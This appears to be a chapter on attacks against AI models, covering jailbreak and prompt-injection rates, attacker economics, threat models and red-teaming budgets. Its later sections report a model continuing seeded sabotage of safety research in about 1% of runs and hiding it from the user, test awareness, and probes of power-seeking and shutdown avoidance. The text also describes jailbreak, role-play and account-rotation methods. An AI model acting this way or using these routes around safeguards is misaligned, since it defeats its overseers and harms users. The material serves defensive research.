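The next model resisted known attacks even better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour a newer model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models that had tried to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI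 had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the test somewhat fairer.

The system card also reports a test in which attackers respond to the model over several turns. A model passes with a budget of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models here too, so its improvement is not limited to recognising old prompts. Both tests cover the model without the filters that protect the public version.

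Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on who supplied the attacks. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the success rate per query fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra. If each try succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 330 tries for an even chance of success, up from 18. The tests used the same automated approach as Astra's training, which may exaggerate the gain. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected months before Astra's release, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell less steeply, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Because those attacks predate Astra, 8.5% may be too low for attackers who adapt to it.

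## What attackers do in practice and what threat models should assume

Researchers, contractors and competition entrants broke the defences described so far, and all of them were looking for weaknesses. A criminal mainly wants the money or data behind the model and may never look for a subtle weakness if a crude trick works. Security specialists therefore disagree about which attackers a defence should have to withstand. Some would judge it by what likely attackers are able and willing to do. Others would assume the strongest attacker, because a defence that stops only weak attackers fails once a stronger one appears.

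### Cases from industry

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make the best-known case for judging defences by economics. The group included Meta and Norton staff, so it could draw on systems in use.

Its first case is Facebook's defence against spam. Someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots. The second looks for fake accounts and stolen access rights, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attack like Square Attack, which needs a score from the classifier after every small change,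 would get little usable feedback.

Spammers also have to post in bulk, because a single post earns very little on average, and the early layers detect bulk posting. A careful spammer who imitates an ordinary user might get through, but would rarely earn enough to justify the effort. Facebook (2015) described the same reasoning years earlier. Attackers abandon campaigns that lose money, so the company made developer accounts harder to get and worked on detecting spam sooner.

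The second case is a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. These pages used simple tricks, often several at once. The imitated company's name appeared in a different style on 25 of them, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images and 16 left out the name. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of the pages came from a gradient attack, but they could not rule it out, since a finished page seldom shows how it was made.

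In the third case, a 2021 competition, contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors rated them harmless but the pages looked the same. Ties went to the team that had sent the detectors the fewest queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winners used the fewest queries. But the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12, while the winners were two people who finished on day 42, the last day. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They say they first planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up when they saw how few the leader had used. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated most of its work, with little human effort. The contestants adapted their methods to what the rules penalized, and query counts did not measure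 most of the effort and knowledge the attacks required.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 competition in which contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of malware detectors. The winners hid each program inside another one, and all 50 evaded every detector. One of those detectors had won the defensive half of the competition and stopped 77% of all the malware contestants submitted.

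Heuristic attacks don't always work this well. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested attacks on phishing detectors and found that the most realistic ones degraded performance by only 3–10%, and that some detectors were immune. Optimized attacks can also be less effective outside the laboratory. Papers on black-box attacks against image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) found such attacks less effective when run directly on commercial cloud services.

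### How systems in use differ from those in papers

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems at companies around the world. Each described one project, including what an outsider could see or change. Only 4.1% of the projects gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. Black-box evasion was possible on 34.6% of the projects.

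The researchers then compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box evasion attacks need. About 19% of participants did not answer the question about how many queries outsiders could make.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of projects | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
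| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Few projects set their query limit at the number most of the papers assume. The attacks can still do harm, because one that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher, and about a quarter of the projects allowed at least 1,000. The figure for white-box access may also understate the risk. Almost half of the participants fine-tuned someone else's model, and if that model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate.

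Papers on poisoning also often assume that the attacker controls more data than is likely in practice. In 13 of 16 papers on general poisoning and 20 of 32 on backdoors, the attacker changes 10–30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and 30.3% took none. But an attacker may need far less, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with only 250 documents. A company that gets even a small part of its data from the web is therefore exposed.

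Grosse and colleagues ran the survey in the spring and summer of 2023 and did not include people who worked only with products like ChatGPT. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the many services companies have since built on commercial language models. Anyone with an account can usually query these services.

### The cheapest working route

The economic argument assumes that attackers go ahead only if they expect to gain more than they spend, and that they take the cheapest route that works. Apruzzese and colleagues stated the second assumption as a general rule in a 2023 talk about their paper. If both hold, a defence helps only when it makes the cheapest route more expensive or the goal less valuable.

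To put this in symbols, let V be the value of the goal to the attacker. An attempt by route i costs cᵢ, including computation, labour and the risk of punishment, and succeeds with probability sᵢ. The attempt is worth making if sᵢV > cᵢ, which is the same as

cᵢ / sᵢ < V

If attempts are independent, cᵢ / sᵢ is also what an attacker who keeps trying spends on average per success. The attacker chooses the route where it is lowest, so the system is only as secure as

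C* = minᵢ (cᵢ / sᵢ)

and attacking stops being worthwhile once C* reaches V.

Suppose a successful attack costs $5 with templates, $10 with a gradient attack and $40 with a new prompt written by an expert. Defence A makes gradient attacks 20 times as expensive without affecting templates, while Defence B makes templates four times as expensive without affecting gradient attacks.

| Cost per success | No defence | A | B | A and B |
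|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | $5 | $5 | $20 | $20 |
| Gradient attack | $10 | $200 | $10 | $200 |
| Expert's new prompt | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| **Cheapest route** | **$5** | **$5** | **$10** | **$20** |

Defence A achieves nothing on its own, because the attacker was going to use templates anyway. Defence B alone would quadruple the attacker's cost if templates were the only option, but it only doubles the cost because the attacker can switch to the gradient attack. Adding A to B doubles the cost again. An attacker whose goal is worth $15 would go ahead against either defence alone but not against both. Protection from gradient attacks can therefore be valuable, but only once there is a defence against templates.

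Real defences can be just as uneven across attacks. The extra safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested on Qwen3 increased the resources PAIR needed but made GCG more successful.

The minimum also includes attacks that bypass the model. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) draws on a test attack against Microsoft's own systems and concludes that ordinary access controls and permissions still do the most to protect systems that use machine learning. If the attacker in the example could get the same result with a stolen password that costs $3, neither defence makes any difference.

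When an attacker must pass several layers one after another, the layers' effects multiply. If each of Facebook's four layers independently stopped 80% of spam, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get through. At one cent per attempt, each post that reached readers would cost the spammer $6.25 on average, probably more than it earned. The layers are unlikely to be independent, though, since a convincing stolen account may help a spammer get past several of them.

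Defenders also have to consider their own costs. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a company should switch to a robust model that makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by switching, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

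cₐ p (A − z) > cₙ (1 − p) z

The left side is the attack damage the company avoids, and the right side is the cost of the additional ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this simplifies to z < pA. A company whose model is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of inputs can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need it.

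That conclusion depends heavily on what a successful attack costs. If it costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same company could give up almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much. Borrowers often repay loans that were approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't return it.

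### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, as long as the key stays secret. In machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means testing a defence against someone who knows exactly how it works. Employees change jobs, companies publish papers, and patient attackers can learn a lot from a system's responses, so a defence that depends on secrecy may stop working without warning.

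Past tests support this view. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong until someone designed attacks for them. Testing against typical attackers would not have exposed their weaknesses.

Attackers also copy each other, so the typical attacker's costs depend on what the best attacker has already found and published. The strongest attacker therefore matters even if one accepts the economic argument, because C* is the cheapest route that anyone has made available.

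The methods attackers use today depend on today's defences. Attackers who succeed with simple methods have little reason to try optimized ones, so their behaviour doesn't show how well a system would resist optimized attacks. If a provider blocks the simple attacks, its attackers will either give up or try something harder, and past attacks don't show how many would do each.

Kerckhoffs's principle, however, is about what attackers know and does not imply that they have unlimited resources. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and anyone who could try them all would break it. Cryptographers consider it secure because nobody has enough computing power to do that. Threat models in machine learning need a similar limit, since almost any model that makes mistakes will fail if the attacker has unlimited tries.

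One reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper asked them to distinguish between defences that hold against an attacker who can only send queries and defences that hold only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. The reviewer considered only the first assumption reasonable. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with the distinction but thought it unfair to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge, if such attackers are likely in practice.

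Much of the disagreement goes away if a threat model treats attackers' knowledge and resources separately. A provider can limit queries and keep its weights on guarded servers, but it can't guarantee that its methods stay secret. A sensible threat model therefore assumes that attackers know how the defence works and sets realistic numerical limits on their resources.

### What the records leave out

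Records of real attacks contain few optimized ones. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Attacks that succeed quietly are less likely to get into such records. The 100 phishing pages came from those that the detector was unsure about. If an optimizer had produced a page that the detector confidently rated harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts. Suppose that 10% of all attacks are optimized, and that a company notices half of the crude attacks but only 2% of the optimized ones. The optimized share of the attacks it records is then

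(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.4%

A sample of 100 recorded attacks would probably contain no optimized ones, even though one attack in ten was optimized. The detection rates are invented, but they show how little such a sample can rule out.

More recent evidence shows a similar gap between published attacks and those used in practice. In April 2026 Google reported searching for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each cover two to three billion web pages. It looked for well-known phrases, sorted the results with its Gemini model and had people check them. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide AI systems or keep them away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. These were crude, and Google saw no sign of large-scale use of the methods researchers had published in 2025.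 Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

A search for well-known phrases mainly finds crude injections, because a string of meaningless tokens like the ones GCG produces would not contain those phrases. The archive also leaves out most social media. For both reasons, the search is only weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, though it is good evidence that crude ones are common.

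### Attackers with large budgets or other motives

Governments can spend far more on an attack than most criminals, yet they also use simple methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hacking groups linked to China and North Korea used AI models to look for software flaws. They began by giving the model a false role. One group presented its work on routers as a security expert's audit. Assigning a false role is a heuristic attack, similar to the role-play templates in JailBroken. Attackers also used automated sign-ups, free trials and a series of accounts to get around usage limits.

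A large budget weakens the assumption that attackers give up when costs rise, because a government may value the goal at more than any defence could make it cost. Well-funded attackers still have reason to take the easiest route, since a simple trick saves time and doesn't reveal better methods to the defender. State hackers' use of role-play is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if it stopped working. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even governments have limits, and that a paper which assumes a state attacker should say so.

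The first premise also fits badly when the reward isn't money. Many of the injections Google found were pranks or experiments, and contestants spent weeks on the phishing competition partly for the challenge. Making an attack harder may even attract such people. Their number also matters because only one of them has to succeed and publish the result.

### AI agents make skill cheaper

In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that when attacking a malware detector, building a tool that produces many different malicious files with no obvious common feature takes more work than the optimization. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

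AI coding agents make this kind of engineering easier. They can also improve the optimizer itself, as the agent in *Claudini* did when it built better attacks out of published ones. Attackers once had to understand the research, adapt the code and find out why it failed, but an agent with some computing time can now do much of that work.

Recent misuse reports suggest that hacking in general now requires less skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate their AI tools, not in technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the findings, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

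Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the security news site CyberScoop, these include a workshop, run by Chinese undergraduates, that produced programs for exploiting software flaws. CyberScoop summarises the report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

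Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a case that supports the same conclusion. Criminals planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to bypass its two-step login on many systems at once. The group is highly confident that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, partly because their exploit code had textbook formatting and included an invented severity score. The group may have discovered the plan before the criminals could carry it out.

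Attackers don't necessarily use the most capable model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, where someone used Claude's answers to train another model. The weaker models may have been cheaper, easier to get or less well guarded, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse of the stronger ones.

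These reports mostly cover people using AI to attack ordinary computer systems, not criminals running optimized attacks on AI models, but the same savings in skill would apply. In the earlier example with both defences in place, the gradient attack cost $200 and templates cost $20. If most of the $200 paid for expert labour and an agent cut the total to $15, the cheapest attack would cost $15 instead of $20, even though neither defence had changed. An attacker whose goal is worth $18 would then go ahead. Agents can also write templates, so those may get cheaper too, and nobody has measured which cost is falling faster. Because both costs can change, any estimate of them should include the date it was made.

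### What a threat model should state

Papers often describe the attacker only as "white-box" or "black-box", and Apruzzese and colleagues found that these terms mean different things to different researchers. For example, a white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another. They recommend saying what the attacker knows and can do for each part of the system, including any filters and preprocessing.

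The table shows what a fuller threat model might contain for a public chatbot. The two attackers and all the numbers are hypothetical.

| | Small-time fraudster | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | sees only the answers; knows the published defences | sees only the answers; knows every defence in detail; has similar open-weight models |
| **Computation** | $10 per goal | $1 million in total |
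| **Skill** | copies public jailbreaks; uses a coding agent | several specialists working for six months |
| **Number of tries** | 100 per account, 20 accounts | 100,000 across many accounts |
| **Value of the goal** | $50 | too high for cost to be a deterrent |

A threat model's entry for access should list exactly what the system returns. Prompt random search, for example, needs the probability of the answer's first word, so a provider that hides probabilities blocks that version of the attack. The entry for skill should cover what the attacker already knows and what they can buy, copy or get from an agent.

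Threat models should count tries per attacker, because an attacker can get around a per-account limit by using many accounts. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 100 tries, and about 86% with 100 tries on each of 20 accounts. Threat models should also include what attackers learn from a failed try. A spammer who can't tell which of Facebook's layers stopped a post learns less from 100 tries than a contestant who sees a score after each one.

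A threat model needs two figures for the value of the attacker's goal, the attacker's gain and the victim's loss, because they can be very different. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a commercial malware detector. If the customer refuses to pay, the attacker earns nothing, but the customer still has to repair the damage, and the detector's maker may be paid to help. The attacker's gain helps predict whether an attack will happen, while the harm to everyone else determines how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

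## How to divide a red-teaming budget

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find faults before anyone else does. A red team that tests alignment, meaning whether an AI model does what its developers and users intend, may have to answer three questions. How often will the model fail in ordinary use? What can a determined attacker force it to do? And will it misbehave on some rare input that nobody designed to cause trouble, such as when an agent that manages servers comes across a plan to shut it down?

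A finding can matter a great deal for one of these questions and not at all for another. A suffix of twenty meaningless tokens that gets past a model's safety training is useful to an attacker. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, however, there are about 10⁹⁰ such suffixes, so no ordinary user will ever type that one by accident. The budget should therefore depend on the question:

| Question | Main expense | Supporting work |
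|---|---|---|
| How often will ordinary use go wrong? | broad sampling of realistic conversations | people who check the flagged answers |
| What can an attacker force? | experts and optimized attacks, after a quick pass with cheap ones | repeated sampling of promising prompts |
| Will rare, innocent inputs cause misbehaviour? | broad sampling of unusual situations, with forecasts | experts who design situations, and searches limited to realistic inputs |

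### How often the model fails in ordinary use

Suppose a team runs n independent trials that represent ordinary use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance is 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the test result would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the team would need 300 million clean trials. A single failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.047%. If the test were clean but the judge missed a quarter of failures, the bound would be 0.04%.

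The rule works only if the trials resemble real use. Jailbreak tests don't, because the attacker picks inputs that are likely to make the model fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get realistic trials. The developer takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic judge then counts the bad answers, which gives a forecast that the developer can compare with what happens after release. According to a forum post of the same title, in a study of GPT-5.4 the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories of failure whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

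OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break the company's harassment policy. It also predicts that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of answers under GPT-5.5 to 0.07% under GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester would need about 185,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small at the significance level OpenAI used.

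When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. But the conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and they don't include images or audio. People may also ask a more capable model for different things.

Agents need tests on whole tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur in as many as one task in 18,000, and it could be more common among customers whose work differs from OpenAI's.

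### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A trial that ends in a safe answer is still informative, because the model might have had a small probability of giving a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each query and use the highest values to predict how the model will behave on far more queries.

They convert each probability p into a score,

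ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as the query becomes more dangerous. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. If the trend holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two-thirds again. The worst query in 10,000 then has about a 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 100,000 has about a 1.7% chance. Even if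 the testers saw no failures, they would predict that a query in the larger set fails about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

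Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

The forecasts rely on only ten scores, so a lucky or unlucky sample can tilt the line. The longest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, far less than the step from a test of 1,000 queries to a service that handles billions. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false when attackers learn from refusals. It is therefore more useful for forecasting ordinary use than for estimating what a determined attacker can do.

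### Rare misbehaviour that nobody provoked

Jones and colleagues also applied their method to misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which the misaligned option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. A model's quiz answers may differ from its behaviour during real work, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would predict the behaviour of agents.

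Forecasts of this kind depend on danger rising gradually from one query to the next. A backdoor may not follow this pattern, because the model can have very low scores on every input without the trigger. The line through the ten highest scores would then miss it. Finding a backdoor takes other methods, such as checking the training data. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 included a review of training data and monitoring of the model's use inside the company.

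Optimization can look for rare failures directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may find a failure so rare that it would never come up in use, or miss a common one because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck. A red team can reduce the number of unrealistically rare failures it finds by searching only over realistic situations, for example by having a model vary the details of an office task. When the search finds a failure, the team should randomly change the names, dates and wording and run the task again. A failure that survives most of these changes is much more likely to occur in practice than one that depends on the exact text.

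Experts can also construct situations that random sampling would rarely produce. OpenAI describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol work as a research agent. The institute found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted. It then placed the model in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those, its messages to the user did not disclose what its reasoning showed. The 1% figure does not predict how often the model would commit sabotage in ordinary use, because real tasks seldom start with sabotage already under way.

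The model also showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 3.2% of the unprompted runs and 9% of the others. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate will be too low however many runs the team pays for. Replaying conversations from real users may reduce this problem because they look like ordinary use.

### What a determined attacker can force

Red teams should try cheap attacks first because a single success shows that the system is vulnerable. If a stock template gets a harmful answer and a person confirms it, no result from a more advanced attack can change that finding. If the template fails, the team has learned only that this template doesn't work.

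Suppose a team believes there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness, and that its collection of templates would find such a weakness 40% of the time. If the templates find nothing, the chance that a weakness exists falls only to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If an adaptive search that would find it 90% of the time also finds nothing, and its errors are independent of the templates', the chance falls to about 6%.

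*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows that testing with only cheap attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The study ran four families of automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after each answer. A team that tried only the disguises would have concluded that both models were nearly secure.

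After the first pass, a sensible rule is to spend the next dollar on whichever method is expected to find the most new, serious failures for it. For each method this is

N × u × s / c

where N is the number of confirmed successes, u is the share of them that reveal a weakness the team didn't know about, s is the share of those that are serious, and c is the cost, including the time people spend checking answers. Suppose $10,000 spent on templates and random changes brings 400 successes, of which 5% are new and 60% of those are serious. That makes 12 new, serious failures. The same money spent on experts brings 25 successes, of which 40% are new and half of those are serious, which makes five. The templates have 16 times as many successes but only 2.4 times as many useful ones.

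Templates soon lose their lead because later ones mostly find the same weaknesses again. This table gives invented figures for the number of new, serious failures found with each additional $10,000.

| Spending on the method | Templates and random changes | Experts | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 2 |

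With $60,000, a team that always spends its next $10,000 block on the method that will find the most new failures puts $20,000 into templates and $40,000 into experts, and finds 29 failures. It never starts the automated search, because most of the first $10,000 would go to setup. Spending $10,000 on templates, $20,000 on experts and $30,000 on search would find 32. The team should judge a method with a high set-up cost over several blocks. Three blocks of search find 11 failures, or 3.7 per block, while a second block of templates or a third block of experts would find only three.

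The team has to update these estimates as it fixes faults and learns more. It should also give extra weight to failures that take little effort to exploit, since attackers tend to choose the attack that works with the least effort.

Estimates from small pilots are only moderately reliable. Jones and colleagues tested whether they could use forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to predict which would find the more dangerous query on the same budget. Their predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

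Average efficiency can also be a poor guide to where to spend the next dollar. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' measure of risk gained per unit of computation, templates scored 33% higher than PAIR and almost 25 times as high as GCG on Qwen3 4B. But PAIR's success rate after ten attempts was 12 percentage points higher, so at least 12% of the requests must have worked with PAIR but not with templates. A team that had already run the templates would do better to spend its next dollar on PAIR than on more template attacks.

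### Trained attackers lose variety

A model trained to attack can become very successful while finding fewer kinds of weakness. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process over 24 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a second model answered them, and a judge marked each answer as a success or a failure. Training then made the successful attacks more likely, using the weight

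A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average covers the 16 attacks on the same request. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure −0.6. A success that copies an earlier attack counts as much as one that uses a new idea.

Tava ran the experiment three ways and measured variety by how far apart attacks on the same request were in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Every success figure in the table is against the original, untrained defender.

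| Training | Success before | Success after | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 4% | 84% | 55% |
| Only the attacker learns | 4% | 67% | 52% |
| Both learn, attacker at half speed | 4% | 53% | 71% |

By the last few rounds of the first run, 83–88% of the attacks started with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so the attacker had largely abandoned approaches that worked almost as well. This hardly matters to a criminal, but a red team with an 84% success rate may have found the same weakness many times.

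Each version was run only once, with small models and a single judge. Longer attacks also account for part of the loss of variety. After adjusting for length, the first run kept 68% of its variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also reports the basic result in three earlier runs, which kept 61–63% of their variety without the adjustment. Training several attackers separately may not solve the problem, because all three runs moved towards hypothetical framing, which grew from 7–8% of their attacks to 41–74%.

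Another remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that this slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on new ones. But with some settings, training collapsed and the attacker very rarely succeeded.

*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can also earn a variety reward by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stops growing. It proposes keeping a dictionary of the strategies found so far and rewarding attacks it does not cover. A team should therefore count different weaknesses rather than different texts when it estimates u for the spending rule.

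### How laboratories combine the methods

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. The team recommends starting from the harm a system could do, working back to possible attacks, and prioritizing simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. One model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, but this reflects one group's experience with products from 2021 to 2024 rather than a comparison at equal budgets.

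Microsoft automates broad testing and relies on people where judgement is needed. Its open-source tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, runs attacks such as PAIR and Crescendo, and repeats tests to estimate how often a failure occurs. Specialists assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where automatic judges are less reliable. Testers also play ordinary users, including people in distress, because Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it. In one video application, the weakness was an outdated software component, which a search over prompts alone would have been unlikely to find.

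To test GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined replayed conversations and fixed test sets with optimized search, trained attackers and outside experts. Its best automated universal jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved them, it solved 0%.

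That zero is the result for only one attack. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI let them see the safety monitor's reasoning and the filters' verdicts, which real attackers would not see. The UK AI Security Institute had similar access when it found its universal jailbreaks. This extra information makes experts' time more productive, but the hours they need are then not a fair estimate of how long an outside attacker would need.

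Fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had retired two sets of prompt injections because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. Such sets can still show whether an update has brought back an old fault, and they cost little to rerun.

Anthropic also mixed methods when it assessed Claude Sonnet 5, using outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they report. In June 2026, it used an external prompt-injection test from Gray Swan to compare Mythos 5 with other models. In September, it said its test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns was inconclusive, because the scores had probably reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

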